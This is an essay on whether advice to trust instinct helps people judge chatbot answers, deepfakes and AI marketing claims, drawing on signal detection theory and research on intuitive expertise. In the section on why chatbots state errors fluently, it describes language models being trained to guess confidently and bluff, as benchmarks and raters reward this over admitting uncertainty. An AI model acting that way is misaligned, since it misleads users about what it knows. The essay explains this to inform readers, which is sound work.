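# Does Advice to Trust Your Gut Help People Judge AI Claims?

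## What does "trust your gut" mean when the claim involves AI?

Banks, charities and newsrooms often tell people to trust their instincts when a message or caller seems wrong. The advice predates the current generation of artificial intelligence (AI). Bank of Ireland UK's *Take Five Customer Advice Guide* (2018) tells customers "Trust your instincts" and explains that if something feels wrong "it is usually right to question it". Take Five is a British anti-fraud campaign led by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, with government backing, according to Vanquis' *What is Take Five?*. Guidance about AI now includes much the same advice, but its meaning differs between chatbot answers, sales talk about AI products, and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person).

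A gut feeling, or intuition, is a quick judgment made without conscious reasoning. For example, a parent answers the phone, hears a voice and knows at once that it is their daughter. Analytic thinking is slow, deliberate reasoning that can check or override that first impression. The parent might ask why she is calling from an unknown number, or what would happen if they called her back. The intuition may be based on years of hearing her voice, but the parent cannot easily examine that basis.

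Fraud campaigns tend to ask people both to deliberate and to trust their gut. The checklist in Ulster Bank's *What is Take Five and how does it help prevent fraud?* opens by telling customers to stop and think, and four items later tells them to listen to their instincts. If a leaflet like that prevents fraud, its success does not show which advice helped.

### Three kinds of AI claim

The phrase "AI claim" can mean a statement made by an AI system. In an example from a US government course, a person asks a chatbot for a nearby restaurant, goes there, and finds that a nail salon has replaced it. *Make America AI Ready*, a review of the course by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, calls the example memorable. The person knows that a machine wrote the recommendation and has to judge whether it is true.

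A claim can also involve AI because the content itself may be AI-generated. For example, a caller may sound like an upset relative asking for money. Age UK's *AI scams* warns older readers that fraudsters can copy a voice from as little as three seconds of audio. Here people are judging whether AI made the content, which does not settle whether the content is true. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for investigative journalists, describes a 2019 video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed to 75% speed so that she seemed drunk. No AI was involved, so a viewer could have correctly judged that the video was not AI-generated and still wrongly believed that she was drunk.

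Finally, an AI claim may be about what AI can do. A common example is an advert that guarantees big earnings with an AI tool, which Wells Fargo's *What to know about AI scams* lists as a warning sign. To judge the claim, a person needs to know how the product performs, and they cannot learn that by studying the advert.

Claims of this last kind also go out of date, which can lead people to misjudge images. Early in 2026 the reporter Terrence Lee, in FOX Chicago's *Yes, I'm real*, told viewers to look at hands first because AI still could not get fingers right. But according to GIJN, the major image generators had improved so much by 2025 that hands were no longer a reliable sign. Its author describes watching an experienced fact-checker declare an AI image authentic because the hand had five fingers. The fact-checker had looked carefully enough but relied on an outdated belief about what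 AI could do.

### The advice comes in three forms

In its strongest form, the advice means that if something feels off, it is false. WellSaid, which sells AI voice software, tells readers of its blog post *8 warning signs of a deepfake* (2025) to trust their instincts: "if it sounds strange, it is strange". At FOX Chicago, Lee writes more cautiously that when a video seems robotic or too polished, "that instinct is usually onto something". In Blaze Media's *Fooled by fake videos?*, the technology writer Zach Laidlaw ranks the gut as the "second-best defense", after watermarks.

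The older banking advice, Take Five, treats a gut feeling as a reason to question something, whereas WellSaid treats it as the verdict. ConsumerAffairs' *The rise of voice cloning scams* agrees with the banks, advising readers to trust the instinct and then double-check. The distinction matters because gut feelings produce false alarms. One such false alarm prompted the FOX Chicago guide, after some viewers of the station's TikTok about a cold snap could not tell whether its human presenter was real.

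Advice about what to do when something seems wrong doesn't help with a fake that seems right. Age UK warns that the best deepfakes "look perfect, so don't rely on spotting them". AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?* describes Ron O'Brien, a 65-year-old communications executive who went through a phone interview for a job that did not exist. He realized the voice was a bot and listened for mistakes, but heard none. The offer finally struck him as "fishy" because it came within days, and hiring does not normally move so fast. His gut did help him, but it was responding to the hiring process, which he knew something about, rather than to the audio.

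**"You are competent to question this."** This message gives people permission to question a claim more than a method for checking it. Take Five tells people that it is fine to reject, refuse or ignore a request. *5 times our team thought an AI video was real* (2026), from the Canadian science communication group ScienceUpFirst, reassures readers that "you do not need to be an expert to question what you see online", then suggests some checks.

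Critics of the AI industry make a more combative version of the same appeal. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna, a linguist and a sociologist, want the public to become "resistant to hype". In a podcast interview reported by GeekWire, Bender recommends laughing at inflated claims because it builds the habit of thinking "I don't have to accept your ridiculous claims". Bender and Hanna also suggest asking what exactly the system automates, how its makers evaluated it, and whether that evaluation resembles the real task. These questions seem much more useful than the laughter, because their answers can support or undermine a claim, while a person can laugh at an accurate claim as easily as at an exaggerated one.

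One of their own examples supports the questions. In November 2022 Meta promoted Galactica, a language model for science, as able to summarize papers and solve math problems. The public demo lasted three days. Scientists may well have felt suspicious beforehand, but they brought it down by testing it and sharing examples of its fabrications, including fake citations.

**"Doubt everything AI says."** Laidlaw starts with gut feeling but ends by telling readers that "it's safe to assume that nothing on the internet is real" unless they can verify it. Bender and Hanna advise people to rely on trusted sources instead of chatbots, which they call "text extruding machines". The Shorenstein Center's *AI makes it harder to tell fact from fiction* advises voters to "be critical of all content", but also warns of the "liar's dividend", where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake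 once people believe that fakes are everywhere.

A narrower rule avoids some of this. Brookings' *Helping kids question what AI tells them* (2026) advises parents to be skeptical when a chatbot cannot supply a real source that they can find themselves, which is a test an answer can either pass or fail.

### Guides that send people to the source

Other guides put little weight on how an item feels. *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025), from the British fact-checkers Full Fact, describes using reverse image search (looking up where else a picture has appeared), asking whether the scene is plausible, and looking for inconsistencies. A picture of a young Donald Trump on a sofa with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein looked genuine enough at first glance that the writer's partner asked when it was taken, but closer inspection showed that Epstein had no legs. A reverse search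 on another image, of masked men with axes in a hospital, turned up Google's hidden watermark for AI content.

Full Fact says its staff often have to settle for "likely" or "almost certainly", and that they do not routinely use automated detectors because they have not found them reliable. EDMO's *Tips for Users to Detect AI-Generated Content* lists three outside checks first: fact-checking sites, established media, and the history of the account that posted the item.

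The US Federal Trade Commission took another approach in June 2026. Its "Never EVER" campaign teaches people specific things that no legitimate organization will tell them to do, according to GASA's *FTC's Never EVER Campaign Helps Prevent Elder Financial Abuse*. The rule is about what is being requested, so it applies however convincing the fake is.

These approaches all judge the item using information from outside it. That information can clear a real photograph or an honest caller, whereas a feeling of oddness can only raise suspicion. However, these checks take time, and a search may find nothing.

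### Why chatbots state errors fluently

The "feels off" rule works only if false statements feel different from true ones, and there is good reason to expect that false statements from chatbots often won't.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers fit to a huge body of text so that it produces text with similar patterns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one such model, DeepSeek-V3, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". A reader who didn't know Kalai would have no reason to prefer one of these dates over another.

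Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to two stages of development. During pretraining, when the model learns from raw text, it picks up whatever has a pattern. Spelling has one, so misspellings are rare. Birthdays have none. The paper turns this into a bound by treating the model as a judge that must sort statements into valid and invalid:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

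The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term err<sub>iiv</sub> ("is it valid?") is the model's error rate as a judge, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which the authors argue is small after pretraining. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the fraction is close to zero. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will then produce wrong ones at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a judge. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

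Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam by writing "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn", because only the specific date can score. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their ratings rewards a confident tone even when the model is unsure.

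Models may still have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But users see only the wording, which developers have tuned partly to what people like to read. The birthday test dates from May 2025, and newer systems may well make fewer such errors, but the remaining errors may not be any easier to notice.

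### What AI literacy campaigns teach

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and check them. Not all organizers use the term this way. In *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), Data & Society complains that there is little agreement on what it means.

In the United States, both the government and the AI industry are promoting AI literacy. The Star's *AI literacy is trending in schools. Here's why* (2026) lists an April 2025 White House order on AI in schools, a $4 billion Microsoft program and a $1 billion promise from Google. Nonprofit groups run a National AI Literacy Day, which had more than 170 supporting organizations in March 2026, according to PR Newswire's *A New Foundation for Human Flourishing* (2026). Canada held its first AI literacy day on the same date. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and the Canadian federal government also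 announced a national program, planned for September, that aims to reach a million learners.

The U.S. Department of Labor's material on AI mixes encouragement with caution. Its *AI Literacy Framework* covers five areas: understanding AI, exploring its uses, writing good prompts, evaluating outputs and using AI responsibly. In March 2026 the department launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free public course of seven short lessons sent by text message. Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026) reported that the course was intended for Americans skeptical of AI. It teaches that AI "PREDICTS" rather than knows, that it can make up a statistic, and that a worker who submits a made-up statistic is responsible for it.

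Castleman and colleagues praise this stress on checking but are less happy with the quizzes, where the wrong options are often absurd (one blames false answers on a slow internet connection). In another quiz item, a friend tries AI and gets "useless junk", and the answer marked correct is that the friend's prompt was probably too vague. That will sometimes be true, but the item also teaches people to blame themselves when AI gives a bad answer.

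The course seems partly intended to increase AI use. In Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026), an NPR investigation, the head of the company that delivers the course says it "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage". NPR also found that the course links to a video suggesting that people ask a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat. More use is good only if people can also tell when such answers are wrong.

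Advice to trust your gut can lead people to reject true claims along with false ones. Someone who hangs up on every emotional caller and dismisses every chatbot answer will never fall for a fake call or a false answer, but will also hang up on a real grandchild and ignore a correct warning about a mushroom. If researchers count only the fakes people reject, this person will look like a skilled judge. Whether they are studying a "does it feel odd?" rule or a week of lessons, researchers need to include true items and to measure the ability to tell true from false separately from a general tendency to answer "false".

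## How do we tell better detection from blanket distrust?

Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell a skilled judge from someone who rejects everything. The theory was first used to study perception, such as how well people hear a faint tone through noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied it to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, and it works equally well for AI claims that people have to accept or reject.

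### Hits, false alarms and two scores

Suppose a person reads a set of chatbot answers, some correct and some wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a correct answer is a hit, and rejecting one is a miss. Accepting a wrong answer is a false alarm, and rejecting one is a correct rejection. (A false alarm here is misplaced trust rather than the usual groundless suspicion, because the person is looking for correct answers.) The hit rate is the share of correct answers the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accept.

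Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that a high false-alarm rate can have two causes. People may be unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so they also reject many correct answers. Or they may believe answers too readily, so they accept most of the correct ones too. Advice that fixes one problem may not help with the other.

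The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of how true it seems. Correct answers tend to seem truer, but impressions vary, so the theory represents them as two overlapping bell curves, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. The person sets a threshold and accepts whatever lies above it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold sits from the midpoint between them. The formulas are:

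$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, 30% becomes −0.524, 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.674 and 90% becomes 1.282. A person who accepts 99% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a d′ of 4.65, while a person who accepts 99% of both correct and wrong answers has a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.33.

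Suppose a person accepts 90% of correct AI answers and 50% of wrong ones. After reading a warning that AI makes mistakes, they accept 75% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. They now accept far fewer wrong answers, but d′ has fallen from 1.28 to 1.20, so they are no better at telling correct from wrong and may be slightly worse. Meanwhile, c has moved from −0.64 to −0.08. Almost all of the change is in the threshold, as we would expect from blanket distrust.

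Studies differ in the sign they give to c. With the formula above, a negative c means that the person leans toward accepting. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment on generative AI and news, use the opposite convention, so a negative c means leaning toward "fake". Both conventions are legitimate, because treating fakes as the target and putting the matching rates into the same formula changes the sign of c but leaves d′ the same. A reader who sees that c rose after a warning therefore has to check which convention the researchers used.

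d′ has some limitations. The standard version assumes that the two curves are equally wide. It is infinite for anyone who makes no mistakes, so researchers adjust perfect scores, for instance by adding half a response to every cell of the results. It is also noisy when each person judges only a few items, and most experiments probably could not distinguish a fall from 1.28 to 1.20 from no change at all.

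People can become much harder to convince without becoming more accurate. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans were good at telling true political information from false when asked whether it was true. When asked whether they would share it, they were far more reluctant to say yes, but they were as likely to share false items as true ones.

The threshold can also vary with the content. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this "myside bias", the tendency to accept what fits one's existing views, as a separate factor. An average threshold (c) can hide this bias because, in principle, a warning could make people stricter with unwelcome answers and more lenient with welcome ones without changing the average.

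### Discernment is a different measure

Many misinformation studies report a simpler number, the average belief in true items minus the average belief in false ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, call this "discernment" and recommend it as the main outcome. They criticize the many studies that show people only false items, because a treatment that lowers belief in everything equally will look like a success in those studies even though discernment does not change. They found such treatments when they reanalyzed data from seven recent studies.

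Discernment is a better measure than the number of fakes rejected, but it can disagree with d′. In the invented example, discernment, the gap between the percentages of correct and wrong answers accepted, rose from 40 percentage points before the warning (90 minus 50) to 45 after it (75 minus 30), while d′ fell slightly. A researcher could truthfully report either result.

The two measures disagree because of where the threshold started. The person initially accepted half the wrong answers, so their threshold was at the center of the "wrong" curve, where the curve is tallest, and raising it cut off many wrong answers. The threshold was in the thin tail of the "correct" curve, so raising it cut off fewer correct answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers therefore widened, even though the curves had not moved apart.

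Rating scales make it even harder to tell better detection from blanket distrust. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) explain why in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, using an example from marking essays. Higham moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He re-marked his first batch of British essays to bring the average down to about 62%, although his opinion of each essay had not changed.

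They then modeled people rating headlines from 1 to 7, keeping the bell curves for true and false headlines exactly one standard deviation apart so that all raters were equally good at telling them apart. The difference between the average ratings was 0.997 when raters used the whole scale fairly evenly, 1.184 when they were stricter, and 2.180 when they mostly gave 1s and 7s.

Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the curve, or AUC. The researcher treats each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold, calculates the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each one, and plots them against each other. The area under this curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three imaginary groups.

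The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment on *Bad News*, an online game meant to train players to resist fake news, players rated the reliability of seven fake posts and two true ones before and after playing. Afterward they rated both kinds lower, but the drop was larger for the fakes, which the original researchers took as a sign of better discernment. When Higham and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that discernment, measured by AUC, had hardly changed (0.82 before and 0.83 after), while a measure of response bias showed that players had become clearly more reluctant to rate any post as reliable. This one experiment does not settle whether such games work in general.

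Researchers use "discernment" for different measures. Tulin and colleagues use it for the plain difference and use "discrimination" for the signal detection measure, but Gawronski and colleagues use "discernment" for what d′ measures. When a paper reports better discernment, it is worth checking how the researchers calculated it.

For simple accept-or-reject judgments, when exactly half the items are true, the share a person judges correctly is 50% plus half the plain difference. In the invented example, that share rises from 70% to 72.5%. So the improvement in discernment is real if half of all AI answers are wrong, but that may not hold at other error rates.

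### The same warning can help or harm

The base rate is the share of AI answers that are correct. Suppose it is 90%, and the person in the example sees 100 answers. Before the warning, they reject 9 of the 90 correct answers and accept 5 of the 10 wrong ones, a total of 14 mistakes. After the warning, they reject 22.5 correct answers, on average, and accept 3 wrong ones, a total of 25.5 mistakes. The warning leads them to accept 2 fewer wrong answers but reject 13.5 more correct ones.

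If only 30 of the 100 answers are correct, the same change in behavior cuts mistakes from 38 to 28.5.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Mistakes before the warning | Mistakes after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 rejected + 5 accepted = 14 | 22.5 rejected + 3 accepted = 25.5 |
| 50 | 5 rejected + 25 accepted = 30 | 12.5 rejected + 15 accepted = 27.5 |
| 30 | 3 rejected + 35 accepted = 38 | 7.5 rejected + 21 accepted = 28.5 |

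("Rejected" means correct answers rejected, and "accepted" means wrong answers accepted.)

The break-even point is easy to find. Call the share of correct answers p. The warning makes the person reject an extra 15% of the correct answers and accept 20% fewer of the wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the harm and the benefit are equal when

$$0.15\,p = 0.20\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{0.20}{0.35} \approx 0.57$$

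If more than about 57% of answers are correct, the warning causes more mistakes than it prevents. If fewer are, it helps.

After the warning, the person's c is close to zero, so they are nearly neutral between belief and doubt. But when 90% of answers are correct, they make almost twice as many mistakes as before. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make only 10 mistakes per 100 answers, fewer than this person makes before or after the warning. A lean toward belief can be sensible where most things are true. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* similarly proposes that the intuitive "truth bias" may be an adaptation to environments where information is usually accurate.

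Of course, mistakes do not all cost the same, and few people would recommend accepting everything. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as rejecting a correct one. At a base rate of 90%, the warning adds 13.5 rejections of correct answers and removes 2 acceptances of wrong ones, so it pays only if

$$2k > 13.5, \quad\text{or}\quad k > 6.75$$

If a system is correct 95% of the time, k has to exceed 14.25, and at 99% it has to exceed about 74. The more accurate a system is, the more serious its remaining errors have to be to justify this kind of warning.

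Sometimes they are that serious. If a chatbot says that a foraged mushroom is safe, wrongly believing it could be fatal and wrongly doubting it means missing a meal, so k is enormous. For a restaurant tip, the two mistakes are about equally bad. If the chatbot says that the mushroom is poisonous, the dangerous mistake is to reject a correct answer, so distrusting every answer equally is not a safe strategy.

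Guay and colleagues acknowledge that plain discernment treats believing one false item as exactly as bad as believing one true item is good. They suggest that researchers who disagree should weight the two differently, for instance by giving true items more weight because they are more common, and should commit to the weights before running the experiment. The arithmetic seems right to me, but few people designing a public warning will know precisely how much harm each kind of error does.

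Experiments often use a very different mix of correct and wrong AI answers from the one people see in everyday life. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed each participant eight AI answers to hard science and math problems, four correct and four wrong. They chose an even split because, if the AI were nearly perfect, people who trusted every answer would be right most of the time, and the researchers could not tell who was evaluating the answers.

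An even split of true and false items is an efficient way to measure discrimination, but we can't assume that the total number of correct judgments will carry over to ordinary use. In the invented example, the warning would reduce mistakes from 30 to 27.5 in an experiment with half its items false, so researchers might reasonably recommend it. On a system that was right 90% of the time, however, the same warning would increase mistakes by more than 80%. If researchers report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, readers can recalculate the total for their own base rate.

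Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They recognize that this measure has a similar weakness when used alone, because people can lower it by rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. When 90% of answers are correct, the invented warning lowers false trust from 5.8% to 4.3% but nearly doubles total mistakes.

For news, researchers have estimated the base rate of misinformation. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, put it at roughly 5% of people's online news diet in the United States and Europe. They simulated 1,000 people who accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, and scored the result as reliable items accepted minus misinformation accepted. Raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point improved the score as much as eliminating belief in misinformation.

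Their average figures give a slightly less dramatic result, but the conclusion is much the same. Eliminating belief in misinformation would gain 1.5 points (5% of 30), the same as raising acceptance of reliable news by about 1.6 points. On this scoring, a warning that made people even 2 points less willing to believe reliable news would do more harm than any reduction in false beliefs could offset.

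The scoring treats believing a falsehood and rejecting a truth as equally harmful, though Acerbi and colleagues concede that some falsehoods could be extraordinarily damaging. They reply that a true item could counter each false one, and would be as valuable as the false one is harmful. For a poisonous mushroom, believing a correct claim that it is poisonous protects someone as much as disbelieving a false claim that it is safe. The argument is weaker when the correction never reaches the person who needs it. Their estimates also leave out group chats, memes and individuals' own posts, and the share of misinformation may be higher outside the rich countries that most of the studies cover.

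### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers usually discuss how people respond to AI advice in terms of reliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In the invented example, the warning cuts over-reliance from 50% to 30% of wrong answers but raises under-reliance from 10% to 25% of correct ones.

Reliance is harder to measure when people can also work out the answer themselves, because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion without it. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify 216 images alone, then again on another day with advice from a mock AI. This let them count how often people switched to the AI's answer after choosing differently on their own. They had made up the advice, so they also knew which pieces were wrong.

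They also calculated how much each person's d′ changed between the sessions, separately for correct and wrong advice. If people simply follow the AI, their d′ should rise when the advice is correct and fall when it is wrong. If they rely on it appropriately, using good advice and ignoring bad advice, their d′ should rise when the advice is correct and stay about the same when it is wrong.

### Can a person trust a system and distrust it too?

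So far, distrust has meant a higher threshold for acceptance, which makes it the opposite of trust. Some psychologists think the two are separate dimensions and a person can be high in both. Peters and Scharlau define trust in AI as willingness to rely on it, and distrust as a skeptical, vigilant hesitance to rely on it. Someone high in both would use an AI system regularly and double-check certain outputs.

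This view is attractive because vigilance could raise d′, the signal detection measure of sensitivity. Someone who looks up a chatbot's source learns something about that particular answer and can accept it if the source holds up, whereas mere reluctance doesn't help them tell one answer from the next. But the evidence that trust and distrust are separate is less clear. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people's trust ratings fell and their distrust ratings rose when the advice got worse, as we would also expect if the two were opposite ends of a single scale.

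Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, describe three models of how trust relates to distrust. In the first, they are mutually exclusive opposites. The second adds a neutral zone between them, where a person is suspicious and looks for more information. The third, which they favor, treats trust and distrust as separate but related, so someone can trust a system with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it with others.

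Their "healthy distrust" is a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, toward a particular use of AI in a particular social setting, so it is broader than doubting individual answers. Their example is a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict customers' illnesses and set their premiums. A customer may have good reason to distrust this even if independent agencies have certified the system, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk. The distrust could be justified even if every prediction were accurate, so d′ cannot show whether such distrust is healthy.

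Such distrust could lead people to reject useful systems, especially since Paaßen and colleagues count a vague sense that something is wrong as part of it. They accept that this worry is reasonable, but argue that delaying adoption is worth it for many current uses of AI, given the record of discrimination and surveillance. They also review psychological research in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. But distrust also leads people to disbelieve correct information, so its value depends heavily on how unusual the situation is.

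Paaßen and colleagues also admit that not everyone is able to exercise healthy distrust. Some people have to follow an AI system's output because their employer or a welfare office requires it. Others lack the knowledge to doubt it well. The researchers argue that a person has to trust one thing to distrust another. A doctor can doubt an AI diagnosis because they trust their own experience with the disease, and a computer scientist with no medical training might doubt it because of a telltale flaw in the scan. People who reject an AI answer on a gut feeling are also trusting whatever experience produced the feeling, and that experience may not be relevant to the answer.

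## When is a gut feeling reliable?

How reliable a gut feeling is depends on the experience behind it. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who expected to disagree, came to agree on what that experience has to include. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on intuitive mistakes, including his own. As a young assessor of officer candidates in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could predict how each candidate would perform. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

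### Stable cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers who asked them about particular cases found a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

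An intuition like this is reliable only if the environment offers stable cues, meaning things a person can notice that regularly go with a particular outcome. The person also needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The cues don't have to be perfect. Poker players, for example, can develop real skill even though good bets often lose. Stock pickers have little to learn from practice, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

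Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same, and that people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even if it is weak. Expertise is also uneven. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and neither the auditor nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

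### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also mislead. In the early 20th century, a New York doctor became known for diagnosing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before they had obvious symptoms. He was always right, because his hands were carrying the disease from one patient to the next. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful.

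*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where a person learns something with the setting where they use it. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, and differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, a personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, so part of the evidence is missing. If the local university then lowers its standards and the manager doesn't notice, what the manager learned before no longer applies to the new applicants.

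People who pride themselves on spotting AI fakes are in much the same position as that manager. They remember the fakes they caught but don't know about the ones that fooled them, so their record looks better to them than it is. They may not find out about the genuine photographs they dismissed either. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, where people avoid something after a bad experience and so never learn whether it has improved. Someone who gives up on chatbots after one bad answer could easily make this mistake.

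Gut feelings can also mislead people about real footage when it differs from what they are used to seeing. GIJN describes a nanny who spent 29 months in jail because a security camera with a low frame rate made gentle movements look violent. Viewers had learned to recognize violence from normal motion, and that experience did not carry over to jerky video.

### The case for simple rules

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, is more optimistic about quick judgments. He defends heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. For example, if someone has heard of only one of two foreign cities, the recognition heuristic tells them to guess that it is the larger one. They will often be right, because large cities get mentioned more.

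This doesn't really conflict with Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Hogarth and colleagues point out that the recognition heuristic works when what people remember happens to be correlated with what they are trying to predict. A simple rule can therefore work well for years and then fail when the environment changes.

Voices are an example. Kahneman and Klein mention that anyone can hear tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone, and most people have had years of practice with good feedback. "If it sounds like my daughter, it is my daughter" used to be an excellent rule. With voice cloning, a call can sound like the daughter without coming from her. The parent can still recognize her voice as well as ever, and so will feel just as certain as before.

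### Which AI claims meet the conditions?

Whether and how soon people find out if a chatbot's answer was right depends on the question. Someone who follows a restaurant tip and finds no restaurant there knows within the hour that the tip was wrong, and a programmer who runs a chatbot's code may find out within seconds whether it works. Someone who asks about medieval history or a drug interaction will usually never learn whether the answer was right. Even with feedback, it is hard to develop a general sense for wrong answers if they read just like correct ones.

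Gut feelings are probably most reliable on subjects a person knows well. An experienced nurse may sense at once that a dose is too high, and her intuition deserves some trust because it comes from years of working with doses. That experience doesn't help her judge a chatbot's answer about her tax return. Chatbots answer questions on every subject in the same tone, so people can easily move outside their own area without noticing.

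Gut feelings about what AI can do seem less reliable, because the products change faster than most people can gain experience with them.

AI-generated content may contain useful cues, but people who judge it usually get no feedback. In May 2026, people accused a writer of using AI for a story that went on to win the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for doing so. Readers who felt sure either way got no clear evidence of whether they were right. In an experiment, however, researchers know who wrote each text and can tell people immediately.

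### Why untrained readers do badly

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether personal profiles, like those on job, dating and home-rental sites, were written by a person or by a language model of the GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Neither paying them for accuracy (51.6%) nor telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%) made much difference.

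People still agreed with each other slightly more than chance would predict, because they relied on some of the same cues. Jakesch and colleagues compared the cues people used with the features that distinguished the profiles.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | What it actually indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | A human |
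| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | A human |
| First-person speech or family topics | A human | Neither |

The good cues and the bad ones roughly canceled out. It would have been more accurate to label a profile AI-generated whenever any of the two or three people in a separate group who read it had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. This simple rule was right 58.8% of the time. It had the advantage of pooling several readers' judgments, but the result still fits Gigerenzer's argument that using fewer cues can help if they are the right ones.

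The researchers then picked out AI profiles with the features that readers wrongly associate with humans. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written. Anyone who wants a fake profile to feel genuine can do something similar.

People do similarly badly with other kinds of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper about suspicious Amazon reviewers, cites research in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text to only about 55%. It also cites a study in which people reading poems scored 46.6%, worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

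### Feedback can help

Feedback worked better in a more recent experiment. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both passages continued the same original text, so they were similar in topic and style. Each person judged 17 pairs, plus three attention checks. One group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the other saw their results only at the end.

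People who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The feedback group's odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve.

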